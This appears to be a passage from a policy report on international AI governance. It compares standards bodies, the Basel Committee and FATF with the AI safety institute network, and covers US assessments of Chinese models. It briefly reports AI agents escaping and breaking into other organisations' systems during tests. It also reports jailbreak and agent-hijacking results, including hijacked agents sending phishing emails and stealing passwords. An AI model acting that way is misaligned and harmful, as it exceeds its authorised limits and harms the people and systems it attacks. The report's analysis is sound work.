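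Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic both obtained certificates, although no law required them to. Certification reassures corporate customers who have no time to inspect a supplier. Customers learn little from it about any particular model, because the auditor examines the company's procedures. A certified company could still sell software that ranked women below equally qualified men, if its procedures appeared sound but missed the fault.

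### How far one country can dominate

The United States has a strong position on the AI committee. ANSI has run the committee's secretariat since ISO and IEC founded the committee in 2017, so Americans organise the meetings and circulate the drafts. American companies can also afford to send experts for years. Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, since other delegations mostly propose changes to it.

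The votes are harder to control. At the enquiry and final stages, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. Suppose 36 participating countries vote on an American draft, 26 in favour and 10 against. The draft fails despite 72 per cent support, because it can have at most nine votes against. Ten EU countries voting together could therefore block it, while the United States, with one vote, could not block a draft alone.

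Even a successful international standard may not get legal weight in Europe. The AI Act requires sellers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system, and CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate standard for this, although ISO/IEC 42001 had seemed a natural choice. They did so because ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation weigh risks against its own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights. ANSI has no vote in CEN or CENELEC, although American companies can join national committees through their European subsidiaries.

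A country with good experts and patience can influence what a standard contains, particularly on routine matters such as vocabulary and record-keeping. But it can't compel a majority to accept the text, and it has no say in whether a foreign legislature gives it legal force.

### Sardines and the trade rules

International standards also matter because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade directs members to base their technical regulations on them. If a regulation pursues a legitimate aim and follows such a standard, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

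The EU lost a case under the agreement in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, which kept Peruvian exporters from using it. An international food standard allowed other species to be sold under names such as "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained, the WTO's judges found that the EU should have used the standard as a basis for its regulation, and the EU changed the regulation. Although the food standard was voluntary, Peru used it to successfully challenge the rules of a much larger market.

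An AI standard could work in the same way. A country that required sellers of hiring software to follow ISO/IEC 42001 could cite the standard in its defence if a foreign exporter complained, whereas it would have to justify a test it had invented itself. Countries with few specialists therefore have a reason to copy the international text, and the US government has a reason to care what ISO approves.

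This mechanism has two weaknesses. The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet is probably a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are looser. The WTO's appeals body has also lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Article 40 requires Europe's standard-writers to take account of international AI standards that are "consistent with Union values". Nobody has tested whether the WTO would accept a conflict with those values as a reason for departing from an international standard.

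### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of companies to apply EU rules worldwide. Whether a company does this depends on how easily it can offer separate versions of its product in different markets.

Suppose a developer earns €300 million a year in Europe, and an EU rule requires it to add a feature there. Adding the feature everywhere would cost €100 million in lost sales, while a separate European version would cost €40 million, so the developer will make the separate version. Now suppose the rule covers how the developer protects its model from theft. A separate version would mean training and protecting a second model for perhaps €1 billion, so the developer will apply the rule to the only model it has.

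AI companies' behaviour roughly fits this, as they have treated the EU as a separate market where they could. Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU about four months after its American launch in 2023. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold new models that handled images as well as text from the EU, because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both companies' main problem then was privacy law, but the cases show that a developer can leave Europe out, at least for a while.

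Safety frameworks are different because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish one framework for their models, without a European edition, and it would make little sense to test a model for dangerous abilities only for Europeans. The code of practice therefore probably affects how these companies work elsewhere. The size of the effect is hard to tell, because they had such frameworks before the code and California now requires them too. The best evidence for a Brussels effect would be a precaution that companies adopted only after the code required it and then applied everywhere. The AI Office's requests may have produced such evidence, but the replies are confidential.

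The published evidence on training data is less encouraging. In January 2026, five months after the EU began requiring companies to publish summaries of their training material, several leading developers had disclosed little, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Anyone in the world can read a published summary, so the rule should spread without further effort, but it will have little effect elsewhere if companies barely follow it in Europe.

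Confidentiality also limits what the AI Office can do for the Network. The Office may soon know more about unreleased safety tests than any other member except the American and British institutes. The Act requires it to protect companies' trade secrets, so it can teach its partners better methods but can't simply send them the results.

### The American objection and the European reply

The American centre's mandate includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation, and the AI Act is the most prominent target. Most of the models above the Act's threshold are American. Because fines are based on worldwide turnover, a company's American sales can also increase its penalty in the EU. Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

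Americans can also point to a conflict of interest in the job of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office. Her title covers "tech sovereignty", the policy of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology, so she oversees the regulation of American companies and also promotes alternatives to them. The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders strengthened this objection by arguing that full enforcement would benefit European companies. The American centre has much the same conflict of interest.

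The European reply is that the rules do not mention nationality. Mistral AI, a French company, has the same duties as OpenAI, and the first requests went to companies around the world. Any company that wants to sell to the EU's 450 million people has to follow EU law, just as European carmakers follow American law when they sell in America. The EU can add that the agents that broke out of American laboratories also crossed the border. Washington has also intervened in these companies' business. In June it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers overnight, which no European regulator has done.

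I find no good public estimate of what the duties cost.

To comply with the Act, a developer that already tests its models and publishes a safety framework probably pays mainly for documentation and lawyers, which cost little compared with training a model. The burden is heavier for a company that would otherwise do neither, but the law is meant to make such companies do both. The complaint that the Act is uncertain is stronger than the charge that it discriminates, since even European lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes during testing.

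Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that Trump has threatened tariffs in response to EU fines on technology companies. A tariff on European cars would hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, and they would complain to their governments. As an alternative to a fine, the Act lets a company offer commitments to reduce a risk, which the Commission can make legally binding to close the matter.

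## Banking and anti-money-laundering rules agreed without treaties

Bank supervisors from different countries have written rules together since 1974, and most of the world's large banks now follow them. The supervisors have no power to fine one another, whereas the EU can fine a company that breaks its AI law. In 1989 the G7 countries created a second group, which sets standards for laws against money laundering. Neither group rests on a treaty, so both resemble the Network more closely than the EU does.

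### A committee whose decisions have no legal force

The members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision are central banks and bank supervisors from countries that include the United States, China and India. Its *Charter* states that the Committee has no "formal supranational authority" and that its decisions "do not have legal force". Banks are legally bound by a Basel standard only if their own country has made it law, and no treaty requires a country to do so.

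The Committee's members have, however, promised to put the standards into domestic rules by an agreed date and to let the Committee review the result. They decide by consensus, so no member can complain that the others outvoted it. Each sends a senior official with the authority to commit their institution, who may well run the office that will write the rule at home.

The Basel Committee's example makes the Network's lack of legal personality look like less of a handicap. According to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, the Committee has no legal personality either, yet countries outside it widely adopt its standards. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, provides the Committee's secretariat, but most of the secretariat's professional staff are on temporary loan from the Committee's members.

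### One capital rule, from Basel to American law

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits, which it has to repay, and partly with capital, which comes from shareholders and past profits. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses first. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, must be at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, with another 2.5 per cent as a buffer. A bank that uses some of the buffer can keep operating, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

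Risk weights make a bank hold more capital against riskier loans. Suppose an American bank has the following assets.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loans to companies** | $60 billion | 100% | $60 billion |
| **Mortgages** | $40 billion | 50% | $20 billion |
| **US government bonds** | $10 billion | 0% | $0 |
| **Total** | $110 billion | | $80 billion |

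The bank needs 7 per cent of $80 billion, or $5.6 billion, to meet the minimum and fill the buffer.

American regulators published rules for this in July 2013. The Federal Reserve's regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, set the same 4.5 per cent minimum as the Basel text. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, can now order a bank with too little capital to raise more, a power that comes entirely from American law.

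A country can weaken such a rule without changing the minimum percentage, so a comparison of two countries' minimums alone would miss the change. In March 2026 American regulators proposed to cut the weight on company loans from 100 to 95 per cent for banks outside the largest group, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). In the example, the risk-weighted total would fall to $77 billion and the capital the bank needs would fall by $210 million to $5.39 billion. This would not necessarily breach the Basel agreement, which covers internationally active banks.

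### Grades for governments

The Committee therefore has a review team read each member's regulations line by line and talk to officials and banks. The team then grades each part of the rules on a four-step scale and publishes the result. The table comes from two Basel Committee reports of December 2014, *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*.

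| Grade | Parts of US rules | Parts of EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | 7 | 8 |
| **Largely compliant** | 4 | 4 |
| **Materially non-compliant** | 2 | 1 |
| **Non-compliant** | 0 | 1 |
| **Overall grade** | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |

The think tank Bruegel titled its commentary *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. Europe's worst mark was for exempting certain derivatives from the capital charge that covers the risk of the other party to the deal becoming less creditworthy.

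The Basel Committee says many countries have changed their rules because of these reviews, though it is judging its own programme. A bad grade clearly doesn't deter every country. The American proposals of 2026 would exempt "client-facing" derivatives from the same charge, although the two exemptions may not cover the same deals. The Committee has also softened its grading language, replacing "materially non-compliant" with "partially non-compliant" in October 2025. According to a note added to its *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), the change was made for clarity.

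The reviewers compare texts. They do not examine how strictly a country supervises its banks, or whether any particular bank has enough capital.

### How one country's delay spread

The last parts of Basel III, the post-crisis rules, were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. The Basel Committee reports that by the end of September 2026 three-quarters of its members had published all of these parts, but only 47 per cent had put them all into effect.

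The United States was among the countries slow to adopt the Basel rules. Its regulators proposed rules in 2023 that differed significantly from the Basel text. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) estimates that they would have raised capital requirements by 16 per cent for the bank holding companies affected. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to opposition from Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors. A second version in 2024, which would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9 per cent, also failed.

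The regulators made their third attempt in March 2026 and expect it to lower the total slightly (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*). The proposal set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Committee doesn't plan to publish its review of this part of the American rules until 2029.

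Other countries did not want their banks to bear the cost alone. The Bank of England announced a one-year delay, to January 2027, to wait for more clarity about American plans. Britain's final rules keep that date but postpone the part on banks' own models of trading risk until 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). EU law allows the Commission to soften the rules on trading risk for up to three years, or postpone them for up to two, if other countries deviate significantly, according to a Council of the EU document. In June 2026 the Commission chose to soften them. The rules will start on time in January 2027, but a multiplier will cancel any increase in capital until the end of 2029, according to the banking lobby AFME (2026).

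This follows the logic of the precaution table, in which each side does better by skipping a costly precaution. The damage has been limited, though. The revised credit-risk rules are in force in about 85 per cent of member jurisdictions, while the trading-risk rules, which cover the area where banks compete most directly across borders, are in force in just over 40 per cent. Nearly all members have told their banks to apply the full set by April 2027. The Committee got most of what it wanted without penalties, but about four years late.

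### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has forty recommendations for preventing it, including that countries make laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not law, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most through regional bodies linked to the FATF.

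Experts from other countries check this in a "mutual evaluation". They read the country's laws, visit, and give two sets of marks, one for whether the rules exist and one for whether they work. A country might have a flawless law on suspicious payments and still get a poor mark for how well it works because its police never open the banks' reports. The fifth round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last almost six years. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, expect the new round's greater emphasis on results to make good marks harder to get.

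The FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix these weaknesses under increased monitoring. The "black list" is for countries that have failed to act and don't cooperate, and it has long included North Korea and Iran.

Grey-listing works through banks and does not itself prohibit any payment. A Kenyan importer who pays a supplier in dollars usually depends on a correspondent bank, a large foreign bank that holds an account for the importer's own bank. If the payment turns out to be illicit, American regulators may fine the correspondent. Once Kenya is on the list, as it was from February 2024, the correspondent may ask more questions, charge more or close the account. The banks punish the country to protect themselves, whether or not they care about the FATF's aims. The political scientist Julia Morse called this "market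 enforcement".

### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which covered 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after a listing. *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted*, published by The Shift News, applied this estimate to Malta. The €250 million in that article is about 7.6 per cent of Malta's quarterly GDP at the time, so the percentage appears to refer to quarterly output.

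Badly governed countries are more likely to be listed and would attract less investment anyway, so a simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries would mislead. The IMF study used a method called double lasso to reduce this bias. From a long list of facts about each country, a program picks those that best predict capital inflows and those that best predict a listing. The final estimate compares listed with unlisted countries while holding both sets of facts constant. The method keeps researchers from choosing controls that suit them, but it can't correct for unmeasured factors, such as a scandal that both scared investors and alarmed the FATF.

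Other researchers found much weaker effects, and Lagarda and Verastegui summarise several of their studies. Kudrle (2009) found little systematic effect on 38 tax havens' share of world finance. Balakina and colleagues (2017) found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign banks' claims in 126 countries. Farias and de Almeida (2014) found that stock markets and exchange rates hardly reacted. Collin and colleagues (2016) used monthly counts of payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments, though the number they sent did not change consistently.

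Lagarda and Verastegui think annual figures understate the effect, because banks start to withdraw during the evaluation, before the FATF announces anything. They combined a method like the IMF's with one that tests for a sudden drop on the date of publication. Both showed a loss. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Countries that left the list regained only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost.

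For an economy that produces $25 billion a quarter, that means losing $325 million to $650 million, compared with $1.9 billion using the IMF figure. The lower range seems safer to use because it rests on two study designs and better fits the weaker results, but even that loss is large enough to concern a finance minister. None of these figures shows that listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui note that they measured pressure on countries, not the amount of money laundering.

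### What the Network has in common with them

| Source of compliance | Basel Committee | FATF | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power at home** | Members supervise banks and can punish them | Member governments can change their laws | Only the EU's AI Office can give developers orders |
| **Published reviews of members** | Regular, with grades | Regular, with two sets of marks | None |
| **Cost imposed by outsiders** | Mild: foreign supervisors and investors may distrust a country's banks | Banks restrict or charge more for business with listed countries | None |

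Domestic authority matters most for the Basel Committee, because its members can apply the rules they agree on to the banks they supervise. Most members of the Network could not make a company submit a model for testing, even if they all agreed on how to test it. Germany's future institute, Britain's institute and the American centre would each need a new law to require this, or a regulator willing to adopt their methods.

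Published reviews would be much easier to copy. Each year, two members could check a third member's test reports against the Network's own guide, including whether the institute stated the number of attempts and the settings, and whether it kept its final test questions separate. This would need no new law or company's permission, and it would give the guide an effect it may not have now. However, it would improve only the institutes' conduct, which matters less than the developers' conduct.

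### Proposals to certify countries' oversight of AI

Some writers want an international body to do for AI what the FATF does for money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an organisation that would set standards, help countries meet them and possibly monitor whether they do. It cites the FATF and the UN's agencies for aviation and shipping as bodies that check whether governments adopt good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them. It also suggests that countries with inadequate oversight might one day lose access to powerful AI, which would give them an incentive to meet the standards.

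The International AI Organisation that Trager and others proposed in 2023 would go further. It would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. A country would qualify if its regulators applied the international standards to AI developers on its territory. Participating states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. Members would enforce the standards through these trade restrictions, so the organisation would not need its own power to punish governments, and nobody would have to inspect laboratories abroad.

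These officers would have a harder job than a correspondent bank, which has to process each payment anyway and can see the names of the sender and recipient. The officers could not tell from an imported car which AI model helped design its brakes. The rule would work better for chips, because they are physical objects from a small number of manufacturers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines cloud companies as a possible counterpart to banks. Because these companies rent out computing power, governments could require them to identify their customers and could coordinate the rules through a body like the FATF, without a treaty. The main limit of the comparison, according to the paper, is that a developer that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud company. Open-weight models are another gap, because people who have downloaded one can run it without an intermediary who could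 refuse them service.

Grey-listing hurts countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. Similarly, an AI grey list enforced by cloud companies would hurt countries that rent their computing from abroad, but few of those countries build the most dangerous models. The United States and China build most of them, and the list would probably hurt them less because they have their own cloud companies and large stocks of chips. The companies best placed to enforce the list are also largely American, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign users of an American model without consulting any network.

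That adds to an old complaint about both financial bodies. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (2024) argues that the Committee's institutional structure is flawed. Its charter ties membership to the importance of a country's banks, so many poorer countries follow rules they can influence only through consultation. The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but never the United States, which evaluators gave the lowest possible mark in 2016 for letting people hide who owns a company. One bad mark isn't enough for a listing, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but a country that lost foreign investment over its own failings may find the distinction hard to accept.

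Countries under this kind of pressure may also do the minimum that gets them off the list. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025) argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance, at real economic cost. Certifying countries' AI oversight would invite the same behaviour. Passing a law that requires companies to test their models is cheap, but judging whether the tests are any good requires a government to hire people who could earn far more at those companies.

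The index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sorts countries into tiers for their oversight of AI agents, gives some idea of how grading might look. A country reaches tier B if it has policies specifically for agents. For tier A, it also needs requirements on agents' permissions or on human oversight, and evidence that regulators have acted. The evidence requirement is sensible because it stops a country from reaching the top tiers with legislation alone. But a single weak case might satisfy it, and the FATF took decades to move from checking laws to checking results. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which reviews the bodies for aviation and shipping, concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

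## China, the AI summits and the United Nations

China belongs to the Basel Committee, the FATF and ISO, but not to the Network of AI institutes. Chinese developers are the closest rivals of American ones, and many let anyone download their models. The Network's members can test those models, but they have no working relationship with the companies that decide when and how to release them.

### China's institutions and proposals

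China's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and mainly gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to.

The Chinese government checks chatbots through regulation. A company has to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. Under technical rules from 2024, companies had to check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions by hand and reach a pass rate of 90 per cent. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.

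Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Network's guide sets pass marks like these. Along with discrimination and fraud, the forbidden subjects include challenges to the Communist Party's rule, so few democracies would want to use the questions. They could still copy the procedure, particularly the limit on refusing harmless questions, which stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

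Abroad, China presents itself as the advocate of countries that existing groups leave out. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters probably in Shanghai. The proposal focused more on sharing technology and helping poorer countries build their own AI than on testing dangerous models. China has no seat in the Network, so such an organisation has obvious appeal for it. A headquarters in Shanghai would also give China some of the advantages that the United States gets from running the secretariat of ISO's AI committee.

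China has one vote on that committee, the same as the United States, and hosted the committee's first meeting in 2018. If the Network's members proposed a test method to ISO, Chinese experts could comment on the draft and Chinese companies could adopt the result without their government having to join an American-led group. This is probably the easiest way to bring China in on routine matters, such as how to report the number of attempts, though it would be slow because ISO usually takes three years.

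### Five American assessments of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the American centre published five assessments of Chinese models, the last with Britain. It did not need the developers' permission because it could download most of the models and run them on rented servers.

In the first evaluation, the centre compared three models from the company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions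 that would divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

| Model assessed | Main result | Result in the Chinese model's favour |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek R1 and V3.1** (September 2025) | Behind on almost every benchmark | None among the key findings |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** (December 2025) | Solved 40% of the Cybench hacking tasks, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8% |
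| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** (May 2026) | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| **GLM-5.2** (July 2026) | Hacking ability similar to that of an American model from February | Resisted every publicly known hijacking attack |
| **Kimi K3** (July 2026) | Got to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Completed the whole attack once in ten attempts |

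The eight-month figure comes from CAISI (2026), which treated models like students sitting an exam. The centre assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. Among older American models, the closest match to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

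A single ability score doesn't show how a model's performance varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but solved only 32 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 46 per cent for Opus. The centre weighted hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. If it had given mathematics more weight, the lag would have been shorter.

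DeepSeek's own report, which used benchmarks the company had chosen, rated the model level with American models only about two months old. Both estimates may be accurate for the tests behind them. The centre's estimate has the advantage of including two benchmarks whose questions aren't public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on them.

The joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 covered only hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real weaknesses in the software that powers the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41. The assessment also used a simulated corporate network, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so UK AISI and CAISI limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker had already entered.

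### Whether a competitor can be a fair judge

The centre's duties, as NIST still describes them, include assessing "adversary" AI. When the centre's first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A ministry in Jakarta or Brasília deciding whether to use DeepSeek could reasonably ask whether the report was a technical assessment or a promotion of American AI.

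CAISI's methods partly address this suspicion. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so it could not drop tests on which the model did well. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set up the models properly. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a special instruction from the model's developer, Z.ai, that helped the model. CAISI reports that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

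The results also changed as the models changed. In 2025 one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 the comparison favoured DeepSeek, and publishing it helped the Chinese company sell its product. DeepSeek's costs ranged from 53 per cent below the American model's to 41 per cent above.

Most important, other laboratories can repeat the public tests, though their scores will not match exactly. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in the centre's own report and 24 per cent in the joint assessment two weeks later. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, and if the centre had invented a gap that large, a laboratory in Seoul or Paris that repeated the test would probably notice.

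The safeguard tests in the July report are more open to criticism. The American models ran with the extra filters that their developers add for the public, while the Chinese models ran without any. Someone who downloads a Chinese model gets it without filters, so the comparison is useful to a buyer. But it may exaggerate the difference in how carefully the companies trained their models, and a customer of Z.ai's own online service might see other results.

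The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's misleading claims four times as often as the American models did. A neutral evaluator would also have tested for American officials' misleading claims, but the centre's test has no section on them, so an American model could repeat them without losing marks.

Politicians can also influence what the centre publishes. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results "languish[ed] internally for months" while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

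In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. Under the AI Action Plan, it was to publish them "as appropriate". In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Its three 2026 assessments include no such figures. Khanna (2026) asked why, and whether CAISI would test for this in future.

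Foreign readers have good reason to trust the scores, less reason to trust the choice of models to test, and little reason to heed the minister's commentary. Joint tests would make the choice of models easier to trust, because a second government has to agree to it. According to Just Security, the assessment of Kimi K3 was the first that Britain's institute had published on a Chinese model alone. Just Security recommends that close partners run such tests regularly and invite countries outside the Network, such as India, Poland and Taiwan. It argues that Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss the findings as American protectionism. A laboratory in a country that buys from both the United States and China would persuade more people than one in another American ally. Singapore and Kenya, which are already in the Network, are candidates.

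### Models that anyone can download

Open weights make Chinese models easier to test than most American ones, but make the results harder to act on. If the British institute finds a flaw in a model that people have already downloaded, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that users switch, which criminals won't do. The centre notes that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can also remove its refusals.

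This affects any standard that depends on developers' restraint. Suppose ten companies can each build a model that finds weaknesses in hospital computers. Nine hold theirs back, or sell it only with filters, and the tenth publishes its model's weights. An attacker will use the tenth company's model, so the other nine have protected the hospitals only until that model's release.

That time can still be valuable. By the centre's estimates, the best Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier overall in the spring of 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6 four months after Opus came out. If American developers show a new model to hospitals' software suppliers as soon as it can find such weaknesses, the suppliers have perhaps four to eight months to fix them before a model with the same ability is free to download. A shorter lag makes precautions by American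 companies less useful, which also weakens their reason to take them.

Chinese companies pay some attention to norms developed elsewhere. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of the sixteen companies that promised safety policies in Seoul in 2024. In August 2026 it announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). No foreign institute could have ordered the delay. Two weeks is short, and the company still planned to release the weights, but the decision is evidence that the expectation of testing before release has some influence in China.

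A government can also apply its standard to the companies that offer a model, instead of to its developer. Just Security suggests that American cloud providers and software firms adopt NIST tests for the models they host, and that federal contracts later require these tests. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, SP 800-171, began as advice and became a condition of defence contracts. The article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year, six times the centre's current budget. It also reports that Microsoft is the only large provider to have said publicly that it specifically tested a Chinese model.

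Such a rule would apply to a bank that rents GLM-5.2 from an American cloud company, but not to a criminal who runs it on a few powerful computers of his own.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

China has taken part in the AI summits since the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Each summit has produced a non-binding declaration, and the list of signatories has changed more than the content.

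| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Signed |
| **Seoul, May 2024** | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Signed |
| **Paris, February 2025** | About 60 countries, including China, France and India | Refused, as did Britain |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including China and Britain | Signed |

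The Bletchley declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Paris text was mainly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. Vice President JD Vance told the audience there that excessive regulation could kill a new industry. Britain's government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security.

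A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which relies on voluntary measures. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Signing the declaration is consistent with his statement if "governance" means a body that could tell American companies what to do. The American government has accepted joint statements, common test methods and the Network, none of which can give companies orders.

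The summit series shows a trade-off between how many countries sign a text and how much they commit to. The Network came out of the Seoul summit, which had the shortest list of signatories, most of them allies with some technical capacity. The two longest lists include China, but neither of those summits has led to a comparable institution. The change of government in Washington, as well as the number of signatories, may help explain this.

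### The US–China talks

The United States and China have tried separate talks before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, and says the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

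Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). By the time Xi visited Washington in September, both countries had a new reason to talk. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among other models that acted outside the limits of their evaluations.

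The visit produced two agreements on AI. The governments would hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and set up a channel to report incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American version says "super intelligence" where the Chinese version says "AI".

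The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next day, China's State Council and its state news agency still wrote "AI", for example in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). If the United States could not get China to change one word in the English text of a friendly agreement, it is unlikely to get China to adopt a test just because it is American.

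Trump and Xi did not agree on any limit to what companies may build or release. Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). They also did not define an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement had named the people who would staff the channel or described what would happen after an alert.

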